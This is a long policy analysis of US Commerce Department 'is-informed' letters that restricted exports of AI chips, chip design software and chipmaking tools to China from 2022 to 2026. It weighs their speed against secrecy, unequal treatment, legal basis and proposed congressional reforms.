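UDN's report also claimed that Nvidia had placed an urgent order for 5,000 units after the notice, with deliveries starting as early as the end of October, according to TechNode's *Nvidia sends urgent orders to TSMC for banned GPU* (19 September 2022). UDN assumed that Chinese companies could keep buying A100s until March 2023 and H100s until September 2023. But those were the end dates of Nvidia's permissions to support US customers and to handle orders through Hong Kong, and neither permission allowed sales to Chinese data centers.

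Nvidia and TSMC declined to comment to UDN. If the order was real, Nvidia may have wanted the chips for customers outside China or to make A800s, which it was starting to produce. The size of the order is also uncertain. At $10,000 each, 5,000 finished A100s would be worth $50 million. But TSMC normally sells silicon wafers, which each yield dozens of chips this size, so 5,000 wafers would be a far larger order.

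Chen reported in *TSMC sees Nvidia step up pace of orders* that by March 2023 Nvidia was ordering more A100s, H100s and A800s. Demand for AI chips was growing worldwide by then, so these orders are weak evidence of Chinese stockpiling.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* cites an April 2025 Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of new Nvidia chips. That was 40 times the sales at risk in August 2022, so the case for acting without warning was stronger in 2025, although buyers may have wanted many of the chips for immediate use.

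### Two companies with most of the market

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports Nvidia's claim that its market share in China peaked at 95% in 2022, which matches Fubon's rough estimate. Both figures suggest that two letters could cover nearly the whole market. For chips as powerful as the A100, Nvidia and AMD's combined share was probably even higher. Other companies, including Intel and the startup Cerebras, were trying to enter the market but had few customers in China.

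Officials also considered whether foreign suppliers could replace American ones. Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict a technology if a company in another country would take over the sales. Nvidia's dominance reduced that risk in the short term. Its customers had written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have had to redo much of that work to use another company's chips.

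The restriction covered few products. Chhabra said it applied only to the most advanced AI chips on the market, and TechCentral's *With new China AI chip restrictions, US takes aim* (2022) described the target as a narrow but critical part of China's computing industry. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst at Bernstein, thought Nvidia could manage the loss of sales.

The letters covered few products and sellers, but they applied to every customer in China. BIS had tried restricting particular customers before. Intel said in 2015 that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 to get a license before supplying processors for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. In February 2015 BIS added the organizations behind those supercomputers to the Entity List. According to Allen, this ended direct sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university still obtained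 Intel's best chips through shell companies. That experience supports restricting sales to the whole country, though BIS could have done so with either a letter or a rule.

Letters to Nvidia and AMD would cover less of the Chinese market today. In 2025, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards delivered in China, AMD about 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The two American companies therefore had about 59% of shipments. The 2022 estimate measured sales rather than cards, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but Chinese suppliers had clearly become much more important.

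### Correcting problems

Within six days, BIS fixed much of the disruption that the notice caused to Nvidia's own development and logistics work. It did not have to amend a regulation or decide whether other companies should get the same relief.

BIS took longer to clarify the October rule than the letters. The rule restricted Americans who supported advanced Chinese chip factories, but companies were unsure which employees it covered. On 27 October, 15 days after this restriction took effect, Estevez said that he was "not trying to go after the billing clerk" and that BIS was preparing guidance. Many more people had to interpret the rule than the letters, so some delay was probably unavoidable.

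Nvidia's problems in August may also have improved the October rule by showing BIS why companies needed a temporary license to keep using Chinese suppliers to make restricted chips for customers elsewhere. But officials could have foreseen this need without sending a letter. Estevez said they had discussed the chip controls in detail with companies and allies, and had included the license because they expected the rule to disrupt supply chains. He did not say they had learned this from Nvidia.

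BIS learned less about how chip designers would respond. Nvidia began producing the A800 soon after the notice, but the October rule kept the two-part test that made the chip possible.

### Could BIS have published a rule in August?

A published rule can take effect as quickly as a letter, so the letters saved time only if BIS did not have a rule ready. Most of BIS's October controls on chipmaking took effect the day it released them. If BIS had published the chip controls the same way on 26 August, Nvidia's customers would have had no more time to stockpile, and the restriction would also have covered Intel and the server makers.

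The full October rule was probably not ready in August. On 27 October, Estevez was asked why the government had not waited for allies to agree to similar controls. He said his staff had worked for some time on a rule that might be the most complex BIS had ever issued. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," he said. The docket number, which appears to date from 30 September, fits this account. Chhabra had said that day that letters like those to Nvidia and AMD tend to precede a public rule that sets out the reasons and "the full approach". Both answers suggest that officials restricted the most urgent products first and completed the wider policy later, but neither man explained why the chip controls could not have been published separately.

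BIS could have published a much shorter rule than the October one, which dealt mostly with chipmaking, supercomputers, foreign-made products and listed organizations. The chip controls needed only a few new control-list entries and a license requirement for China, and officials had already chosen performance thresholds for Nvidia's letter. BIS was also able to publish rules that week. According to Mayer Brown, it added seven Chinese space and aerospace organizations to the Entity List effective 24 August, two days before it notified Nvidia. New control-list entries take more work than Entity List additions because they need technical definitions that every exporter can apply, but this work is unlikely to have taken two months.

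Martijn Rasser of CNAS and Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export administration at BIS under President Obama, argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that the administration had chosen the right moment despite some flaws in the policy. They were writing about the October controls, so one can accept their argument and still think that BIS should have published the chip restrictions in August.

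Officials may have wanted to avoid revealing part of the policy before the rest was ready. Allen argued that restricting only American AI chips would have been self-defeating, because Chinese designers would have gained customers and could still have had competing chips made abroad. The October rule addressed this by also restricting foreign production and chipmaking equipment. A short public rule in August would have given Chinese companies several weeks to prepare for the October controls. The letters could have prevented this only if they had stayed private, but Nvidia disclosed its letter after five days.

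## What are the objections to regulating by private letter?

When BIS restricts exports by private letter, a company's competitors, customers and shareholders may not know that anything has changed. Companies that receive a letter have few ways to contest BIS's judgment, and they complain that their rivals can still sell. Critics also object to the use of a military control on civilian buyers and to the lack of outside review before a letter takes effect.

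### Secrecy

Between BIS's notice to Nvidia and the company's disclosure of it, investors traded Nvidia's shares for three full days without knowing about the restriction.

ECRA's confidentiality provision, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, requires the government to withhold information "submitted or obtained" in connection with license applications, enforcement and other operations under the Act. This includes applications, licenses, license decisions, and BIS's answers to companies that ask for advice. People cannot get this information through the Freedom of Information Act, but the Commerce Secretary can release it if that is in the national interest.

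Such a rule protects exporters, because a license application can reveal a company's customers, prices and plans. The older Export Administration Act had a similar rule with the same exception. But the older rule covered only information about license applications, according to the passage quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003).

ECRA's confidentiality provision does not mention is-informed letters. BIS could argue that the letters fall under its "other operations", but it writes them itself, so it is not obvious that it obtains their contents from anyone. The argument for confidentiality is stronger for sales data that Nvidia supplied than for BIS's own performance thresholds. The provision restricts what the government may release, and it did not stop Nvidia from telling its investors about the letter it received.

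On 16 September 2022 Kendler confirmed the letters and said disclosure was in the "national interest". ECRA's exception to confidentiality uses the same phrase, which suggests that BIS regarded the letters as confidential until the department decided otherwise. Little was still secret by then, because Nvidia had published the main terms and Reuters had reported the plan for a public rule.

Yet when a questioner at the October briefing named four Nvidia and AMD chips, Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had issued specific letters. BIS may have decided in September to give only a general confirmation, then returned to its usual practice when asked about particular companies and products. BIS did not explain the difference.

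ECRA does not allow the government to withhold export control information from Congress. The chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee can request it, but the committee generally cannot publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy would harm the national interest. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked in November 2020 for all is-informed letters every three months. When he renewed the request, McCaul (2023) complained that BIS had answered the 2020 request only with licensing data on two Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC.

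McCaul asked again on 1 November 2022, this time about the letters connected with the October rule. Three weeks later BIS gave him 13 letters and a two-page reply, and by mid-January it had sent nothing more. Only five companies are known to have acknowledged receiving the 2022 chip and equipment letters. Some may have received more than one, but the gap between 13 letters and five companies suggests that other recipients never came forward.

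BIS withheld the exact thresholds for five weeks after Nvidia disclosed the restriction, when Chinese buyers already knew about it and other chip designers could have used the figures. The best argument for secrecy is that it prevents customers from stockpiling, but that justified keeping the letters private only until they took effect, which they did on receipt.

### Unequal treatment

The trade lawyer Nancy Fischer told a conference in 2023 that some companies consider the letters unfair because BIS does not always send them to competitors. She said the products covered by the letters are not on the control list, so one company may lose access to China while a rival keeps selling there. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents most of the US chip industry, also objected to the 2022 letters, according to Export Compliance Daily.

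In a November 2022 request published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul also asked why some companies appeared to have "carve outs and grace periods" and others did not. Nvidia, for example, had disclosed permission to continue its development work and to use its Hong Kong facility, but AMD had disclosed nothing similar. AMD may not have needed such permission, or may have received it and considered it too minor to report.

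BIS's best defense is that the October rule covered everyone within 56 days. The unequal treatment probably cost Nvidia little in that time, because it had few American competitors and replaced most of its lost sales with other products.

However, section 744.21 did not require BIS to publish a rule. If two small companies made a specialized product, a letter could restrict one of them for years and not the other. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the power itself than to BIS's use of it on AI chips in 2022.

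Publishing a rule also left American toolmakers at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) urged the government to work with other countries to "help level the playing field". In comments to BIS three months later, the association (2023) warned that companies not subject to the restrictions could take over the sales and spend the income on research. It urged BIS to persuade allies to adopt their own is-informed controls, and noted that Dutch and Japanese law already provided for them. The association would evidently accept this kind of control if foreign competitors faced it too.

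A published rule does not guarantee equal treatment, even within the United States. Parts of the October rule depended on whether a Chinese factory made advanced chips, and exporters had to investigate this themselves. The association noted that two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same factory. It asked BIS to publish a list of the factories covered.

The association also objected to the private one-year authorizations that, according to press reports, BIS had given four multinational companies with chip factories in China. It asked for a public license that would last at least two years and that every supplier could read and use.

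### A military control on civilian buyers

One objection is that the US government used a power meant for military risks to cover every buyer in China, including universities and hospitals, in the August notice. The risk that some chips will reach the army may not justify requiring a license for all of them.

BIS has a good answer to the objection about civilian buyers. Section 744.21(b) of the regulation mentions "diversion", which happens when goods reach someone other than the approved or declared user. A sale to a civilian company can carry that risk even if the company has no military business, so BIS did not have to show that every Chinese buyer was itself a "military end user".

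Treating the whole country as one risk is harder to justify. If every sale in China carries an unacceptable risk, the section's detailed definitions of military uses and users no longer help distinguish between customers. The notice then works much like an entry on the Commerce Control List, and BIS normally creates such entries by publishing a rule.

There was evidence of diversion to China's military before the letters. Zafar's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* describes a CSET study that found processors and graphics chips from Intel, Nvidia and AMD in purchase records from China's armed forces. This shows that licensing by customer had not kept American chips away from the military, but not that large buyers such as Alibaba were passing them on.

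Even a low rate of diversion could matter. Suppose Nvidia had sold Chinese customers 35,000 A100s during those weeks, and 1% of them had reached military laboratories. Those 350 chips would fill more than 40 eight-chip servers. BIS could reasonably consider that unacceptable, even if the rest of the chips had gone to civilians. But officials could make the same argument about many useful products, and the regulation sets no threshold for unacceptable risk.

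According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, governments have usually removed products such as consumer encryption from strict control once those products became widely available, and then relied on restrictions aimed at weapons programs and military customers. In August 2022 BIS did the reverse, using one of these targeted restrictions to control a commercial product throughout a country. However, the A100 was not yet as widespread as the association's examples, and only a few companies could supply anything similar.

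Three weeks after the letters, Sullivan said the aim was to keep the largest possible lead over China. If that was the letters' main purpose, the legal argument for them would be weaker, because Section 744.21(b) requires a military risk and a commercial lead is not one. But a court would probably accept the argument that the chips could be diverted to military use, even if officials also had a wider aim. In October BIS avoided the problem by controlling the chips for regional stability instead.

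### Appeals and lawsuits

A recipient can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to change a letter, and Nvidia quickly got permission for its own development work that way. A recipient may also be able to appeal formally. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules allow an appeal by anyone "directly and adversely" affected by an administrative action, which seems broad enough to include letter recipients.

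An appeal would have done little good in 2022. Appeals go to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, and the company normally has to obey the restriction while it waits. Nvidia would have had 45 days, until about 10 October, to appeal. By then BIS had released the October rule, and companies cannot use this process to appeal a regulation.

No court appears to have ruled on an is-informed letter. The closest guide is the FedEx case, which concerned other parts of the export rules. FedEx argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under ECRA and violated the company's constitutional right to due process, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al* (2020). The department replied that the court had no jurisdiction over the first claim.

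The appeals court considered that claim before rejecting it, so a company with an is-informed letter could probably get a judge to decide whether BIS had exceeded its powers. Winning would be difficult, because ECRA expressly mentions individual notices. It also lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

Some lawyers see new grounds for challenging export controls in *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A law review article, Moloney (2025), applies the decision to ECRA's term "national security" and examines due process concerns about the Entity List. Those arguments may not help the recipient of a letter much. The Court based *Loper Bright* on a part of the Administrative Procedure Act from which ECRA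 exempts export controls. The phrase "unacceptable risk" also comes from BIS's regulation, not a statute, and courts have separate rules for interpreting regulations.

Foreign buyers have even less opportunity to respond. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese chipmaker that BIS added to the Entity List in 2022, accused the agency of illegally withholding documents about the decision. It also alleged that BIS had relied on inaccurate information from its competitors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025). YMTC at least knew that the government had restricted it and could ask to come off the list, whereas a Chinese customer affected by Nvidia's letter had no listing to contest.

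Nvidia also had commercial reasons not to sue. It needed BIS's cooperation to get permissions and licenses, and it could sell the A800 without winning a case. The lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that companies agreed with the letters.

### Poorly written rules

In September 2022, a semiconductor executive hoped for a regular rulemaking to avoid badly written rules. If BIS had taken comments on a draft, it might not have had to authorize Nvidia's own work on the H100 within a week of restricting it.

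The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument about the October rule. It said that until recent years, the government had usually consulted the public and its technical advisory committees before publishing new controls that other countries had not already agreed to. Officials could reject the advice, but they learned from it about technical errors and effects on supply chains. The association understood that in 2022 BIS had consulted the committees only on a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe". It asked BIS to publish significant rules as proposals first and to give companies more time before new rules take effect.

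The association also argued that Congress had intended this kind of control to go through ECRA's comment period for emerging and foundational technologies. It said China-specific chip controls were generally the first example given in the hearings on that part of the law. In 2018, BIS named AI chipsets among the emerging technologies it was studying.

When the government publishes a proposed rule for comment, buyers learn what to order before the deadline. Companies also have little incentive to point out gaps that benefit them. Nvidia, for example, had good commercial reasons not to suggest a stricter bandwidth test that would have covered its A800. A comment period would probably have prevented some supply chain disruption, but it might not have made the restriction more effective.

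Publishing a rule does not guarantee consultation either. In January 2025, half a dozen trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents toolmakers, complained to President Biden that his administration had rushed through new chip controls without consulting them (Nellis, 2025, *Chip industry groups slam expected rules in private letter to Biden*). BIS had published one of the rules they criticized that week.

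### China's response

China's government objected on 1 September 2022, the day after Nvidia's disclosure. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of trying to impose a "technological blockade". The Commerce Ministry warned that the restrictions would disrupt global supply chains and called on the United States to stop them and treat Chinese companies fairly.

The warning about supply chains had some basis, since Nvidia itself had warned investors of disruption to its China operations. On the wider complaint, Kendler said in October that BIS had drawn its controls narrowly to limit their effect on trade.

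China objected to the restriction itself, so publishing it sooner would not have satisfied Beijing. In December 2022 China filed a complaint about US chip controls at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organization was not the right body to decide national security questions.

### Proposals for reform

McCaul became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2023 and ordered a review of BIS. The committee announced the results that December in *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). One of the review's recommendations was to address concerns about is-informed letters, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. The review also accused BIS of letting far too much technology reach China, so McCaul was not criticizing the letters because he wanted weaker controls.

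In April 2026 Rep. Michael McCaul introduced a bill that would end some letters unless BIS published them. In remarks his office published as *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), he called the letters "shadow regulations" and said they left one company restricted while its competitor operated freely. He also complained that BIS could make national security decisions without the State Department and the Pentagon.

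The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) is weaker than that description suggests. A letter would expire unless BIS published it, or a regulation setting out its terms, within 60 days. But the 60 days would start when BIS issued a license or other authorization under the letter, not when it sent the letter. If BIS refused every application, the 60 days would never start, and the strictest letters could stay private indefinitely.

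The bill would have changed little for AI chips had it been in force in 2022. Nvidia's permissions of 1 September might have counted as an authorization and started the 60 days, but BIS published the October rule before that period would have ended on 31 October. If AMD received no license or authorization, its letter would have had no deadline.

A limit of 60 days from the date of the letter would have had more effect. BIS would have met the 25 October deadline for Nvidia's letter, but not the deadlines for the toolmakers' letters, which it sent in the second half of July and which would have expired in September. BIS would have had to publish those letters or finish that part of the rule sooner.

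The bill would also require BIS to put license applications under a letter through the same interagency process as other applications, and to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments when it publishes. BIS could still send a letter without their agreement, which was part of McCaul's complaint.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1, but The Lobby News' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) listed votes in both chambers as pending. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, also listed the committee vote as the latest action. In June McCaul tried to attach the proposal to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 60-day period and its starting point.

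On 19 August 2025, President Trump signed a narrower transparency measure passed by Congress. It requires BIS to send two congressional committees an annual report on certain license applications, with the first due in August 2026. Each report must name the applicant and recipient, describe the item and its value, and give BIS's decision, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). One lawyer worried that a leak could harm a company's reputation before the company could go to court.

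The law covers only applications to export to recipients that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or Military End-User List. An application to sell A100s to an unlisted Chinese cloud company would not appear in the report. Congress could already request this information, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out, but BIS must now provide it every year. The law does not require BIS to publish is-informed letters or give them an expiry date.

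## How has the government used such letters for chips since 2022?

BIS turned its August 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD into a published rule within six weeks, and it also followed its letters of July 2023 and November 2024 with rules. It has not done so for any of the three known sets of chip letters from 2025 and 2026. It withdrew one set after about 40 days, relaxed another by granting licenses, and has published no rule to match the third. Reuters reported in April 2026, in an article carried by The Standard, that the Trump administration had used such letters fairly often but had not always turned them into regulations.

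These are only the letters that companies disclosed or reporters discovered, so there are probably others.

### Two notices to Nvidia in 2023

In July 2023 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions outside China, including some Middle Eastern countries. Nvidia first disclosed the notice in a quarterly report in late August 2023 and said it expected no immediate material effect. Reuters reported that AMD had received a similar letter. Nvidia still listed the notice in its May 2026 quarterly report.

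BIS released new chip controls on 17 October 2023, about three months after the July notice. They required licenses for several groups of countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The same rule covered the A800 and H800, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 30 days before the new license requirements took effect. On 23 October, six days after the rule's release, the government told Nvidia that the requirements already applied to its most powerful data center chips (the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S), according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*. The rule also covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090, but the notice applied only to products designed or marketed for data centers.

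In this case the letter followed the rule, so everyone could already read the thresholds and BIS's reasons. The notice only removed the 25 days Nvidia had left before the rule took effect. Officials may have wanted to prevent stockpiling, but a BIS spokesperson declined to comment. Competitors that had received no such notice could keep shipping similar chips until 17 November. Nvidia disclosed the change the next day and expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong elsewhere.

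### TSMC and the foundry rule

In October 2024 TSMC told the Commerce Department that an AI accelerator made by Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, contained a TSMC chip. TSMC had apparently made the chip for a different Chinese customer. On 9 November Reuters reported that the department had sent TSMC a letter restricting supplies of certain AI chips to China, and that TSMC would stop shipping them on 11 November. The letter covered chips made with 7 nm or more advanced processes. Neither the department nor TSMC published the letter, so its legal basis and its cost to TSMC are unknown.

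The October 2022 rule already covered powerful foreign-made chips bound for China. However, a contract chipmaker such as TSMC relies on its customers to say how powerful a chip is and who will ultimately use it, and a customer acting for Huawei could misstate both. TSMC always knows which manufacturing process it is using, so a restriction based on the process is much harder to evade.

BIS released a rule for all such factories on 15 January 2025, 65 days after TSMC was due to stop shipping. It requires a factory to presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data center chip. The factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers in certain countries, as Morrison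 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

In the closest parallel to 2022, the government sent an urgent letter to TSMC, a dominant supplier, and issued a broader rule about two months later. But officials also had a deadline, because President Biden left office ten weeks after the restriction began.

### The H20 and MI308

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule blocked the A800 and H800. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed. That comes to 2,368 on the speed scale BIS introduced in October 2022, just below 2,400, one of the 2023 rule's lower thresholds.

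Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, however. The chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. Memory speed matters when a chip runs a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token, or piece of text, it produces. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and serves a single user. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read all 70 gigabytes, so it can produce about 57 tokens a second. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds and can produce about 48 tokens a second, which makes the H20 almost a fifth faster for this job. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once or trains a model.

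On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Five days later, according to Nvidia, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed it in an 8-K on 15 April, and AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI308. This time a Commerce Department spokesperson publicly confirmed new license requirements for the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* reported.

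Officials cited military users in 2022, but in 2025 they told Nvidia that its chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they acted under section 744.23(b), a power BIS created in October 2022 for supercomputers and advanced chip factories.

Under the EAR, a system counts as a supercomputer, whoever owns it, if it can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a small data hall. Reaching that speed takes about 4,500 H20s at the chip's advertised 44 trillion operations a second. A large commercial AI data center could therefore qualify without any military connection, so the supercomputer rule fits a restriction on ordinary Chinese internet companies better than the ground BIS used in 2022.

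The provision also fits the H20 letter poorly. Its current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, lets BIS require a license for a specific export "to a certain end-user", but Nvidia's letter covered every customer in China. The paragraph also mentions diversion, so BIS could argue that any of those customers might pass the chips on to a supercomputer, but the wording seems written for individual buyers. Neither Nvidia nor AMD is known to have challenged this use of the provision.

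Nvidia first warned that the requirement would lead to a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. According to Computer Weekly, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million and later recorded about that much.

The unshipped $2.5 billion was more than six times what Nvidia had at risk in August 2022. Deliveries also seem to have been speeding up. Nvidia sold about $64 million of H20s a day in the first 72 days of its quarter, which began on 27 January. To ship the other $2.5 billion in the last 19 days, it would have needed to sell about $130 million a day. Chinese customers may have ordered early because they expected a restriction, although production schedules could also explain the increase.

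This time Nvidia had no quick substitute like the A800. The H20 was itself a substitute, and a chip that fell below the new limits on both kinds of bandwidth would have been much less useful for running models.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted, and AMD made a similar announcement about the MI308. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer connected the change to a US-China agreement under which China appeared to be licensing exports of rare earth minerals again. BIS did not need to amend a regulation, because it had never published one. It kept the license requirement in place and began approving licenses.

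Nvidia received its licenses in August. Officials told the company they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but they published no regulation requiring it. Such a regulation would have faced legal obstacles, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging a fee for a license application.

Nvidia reported only about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses, so a 15% share would be about $9 million. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip and had publicly questioned whether it contained hidden vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia's total sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

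BIS has not put the letter's bandwidth test into a published rule. In May 2026, thirteen months after the notice, Nvidia still said the government had "informed" it of the H20 requirement.

### Chip design software

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check billions of transistors. Three suppliers dominate the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* cites estimated 2021 market shares of 32% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens. As with AI chips in 2022, BIS could restrict most of the market by writing to a few companies.

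BIS notified Cadence and Siemens on 23 May 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) reports that Cadence needed a license for software and technology classified under 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. On its face, that included an American company's design office in Shanghai. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported that BIS had cited an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a military end use. That language comes from section 744.21, so BIS had returned to the legal basis it used in August 2022, only weeks after choosing the supercomputer provision for the H20.

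Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, six days after its two main competitors, Cadence and Siemens, and until then could still legally supply Chinese customers that they could not. It had to suspend the quarterly and annual financial forecasts it had issued on 28 May (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens restricted access to the affected software while it tried to work out what the new controls meant for its customers, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

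On 2 July BIS told Synopsys that it had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect, and Cadence and Siemens announced the same. The restrictions had lasted 34 days for Synopsys and 40 for the other two. Synopsys had earned nearly $1 billion in China in its 2024 fiscal year, about 16% of its total revenue. At that rate, 34 days of sales would be worth about $93 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because customers could sign delayed contracts after the restrictions ended.

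BIS did not explain why a military risk it had considered unacceptable in May was acceptable by July. The software and the customers were the same, but relations between the two governments had changed, and in June they had agreed to ease some of their recent export restrictions. If BIS had imposed the requirement by rule, it would have had to publish an amendment to remove it and probably give reasons.

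### Two Hua Hong plants

In the week before 28 April 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to at least a handful of chipmaking equipment companies about Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Reuters' sources believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The letters restricted tools and other materials for Fab 6 in Shanghai and for a plant called 8a that is thought to be under construction.

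The company's website lists Fab 6 as a 28 and 22 nm factory, well outside the range of the US controls on advanced processors. But Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong's contract manufacturing business, Huali, was preparing to make 7 nm chips, which only SMIC had mastered in China. Work had begun at Fab 6 the year before. Huali planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production there.

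Without a letter, a supplier that relied on Hua Hong's website could easily have concluded that the plant did not make advanced chips. A letter removes that uncertainty for the companies that receive it. BIS has not disclosed its legal basis, but paragraph (b) fits well because Hua Hong is a specific end user with specific plants.

The letters again had the weakness that they bound only the companies that received them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called them overdue but told Reuters they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank, pointed to foreign suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and noted that neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US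 trade sanctions.

One of Reuters' sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially on a plant still being built or converted. None of the three toolmakers commented. On the day of the report, Lam's shares closed down 3.1%, KLA's 4.7% and Applied Materials' 5.8%. But the toolmakers' shares were already down 5% to 6% on other news before the story appeared, according to investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026). Lam evidently recovered some of its loss afterwards, so these falls are very weak evidence of the cost of the letters.

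BIS is not known to have withdrawn the letters or extended them to other companies by rule. It could also have put Hua Hong on the Entity List, which would have bound every supplier. By late July it had not done so, and it had added no company to that list since October 2025.

### What BIS published instead

In 2026 BIS published two important chip rules, one that loosened controls and one that tightened them. Neither began as a known letter.

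The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China chips such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It took effect on publication, 15 January, with no comment period. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on BIS's speed scale. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier.

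An exporter must also meet several conditions. Its total shipments of the product to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and sales to China must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement also lets the government collect a 25% tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule left the presumption of denial in place for chips sent to China directly from abroad, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States first, where the tariff applies. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) in November, senior Democrats in both chambers called this an apparent unconstitutional tax on exports. They also said the Commerce Department had approved sales to companies with Chinese government and military ties, some with no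 physical presence at their listed addresses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

A published rule set out the conditions for H200 sales, but the individual licensing decisions stayed private, as they do for most exports. Nvidia received licenses for small quantities starting in February 2026. By May it had earned nothing from them and still did not know whether China would let the chips in. Its 17 November forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

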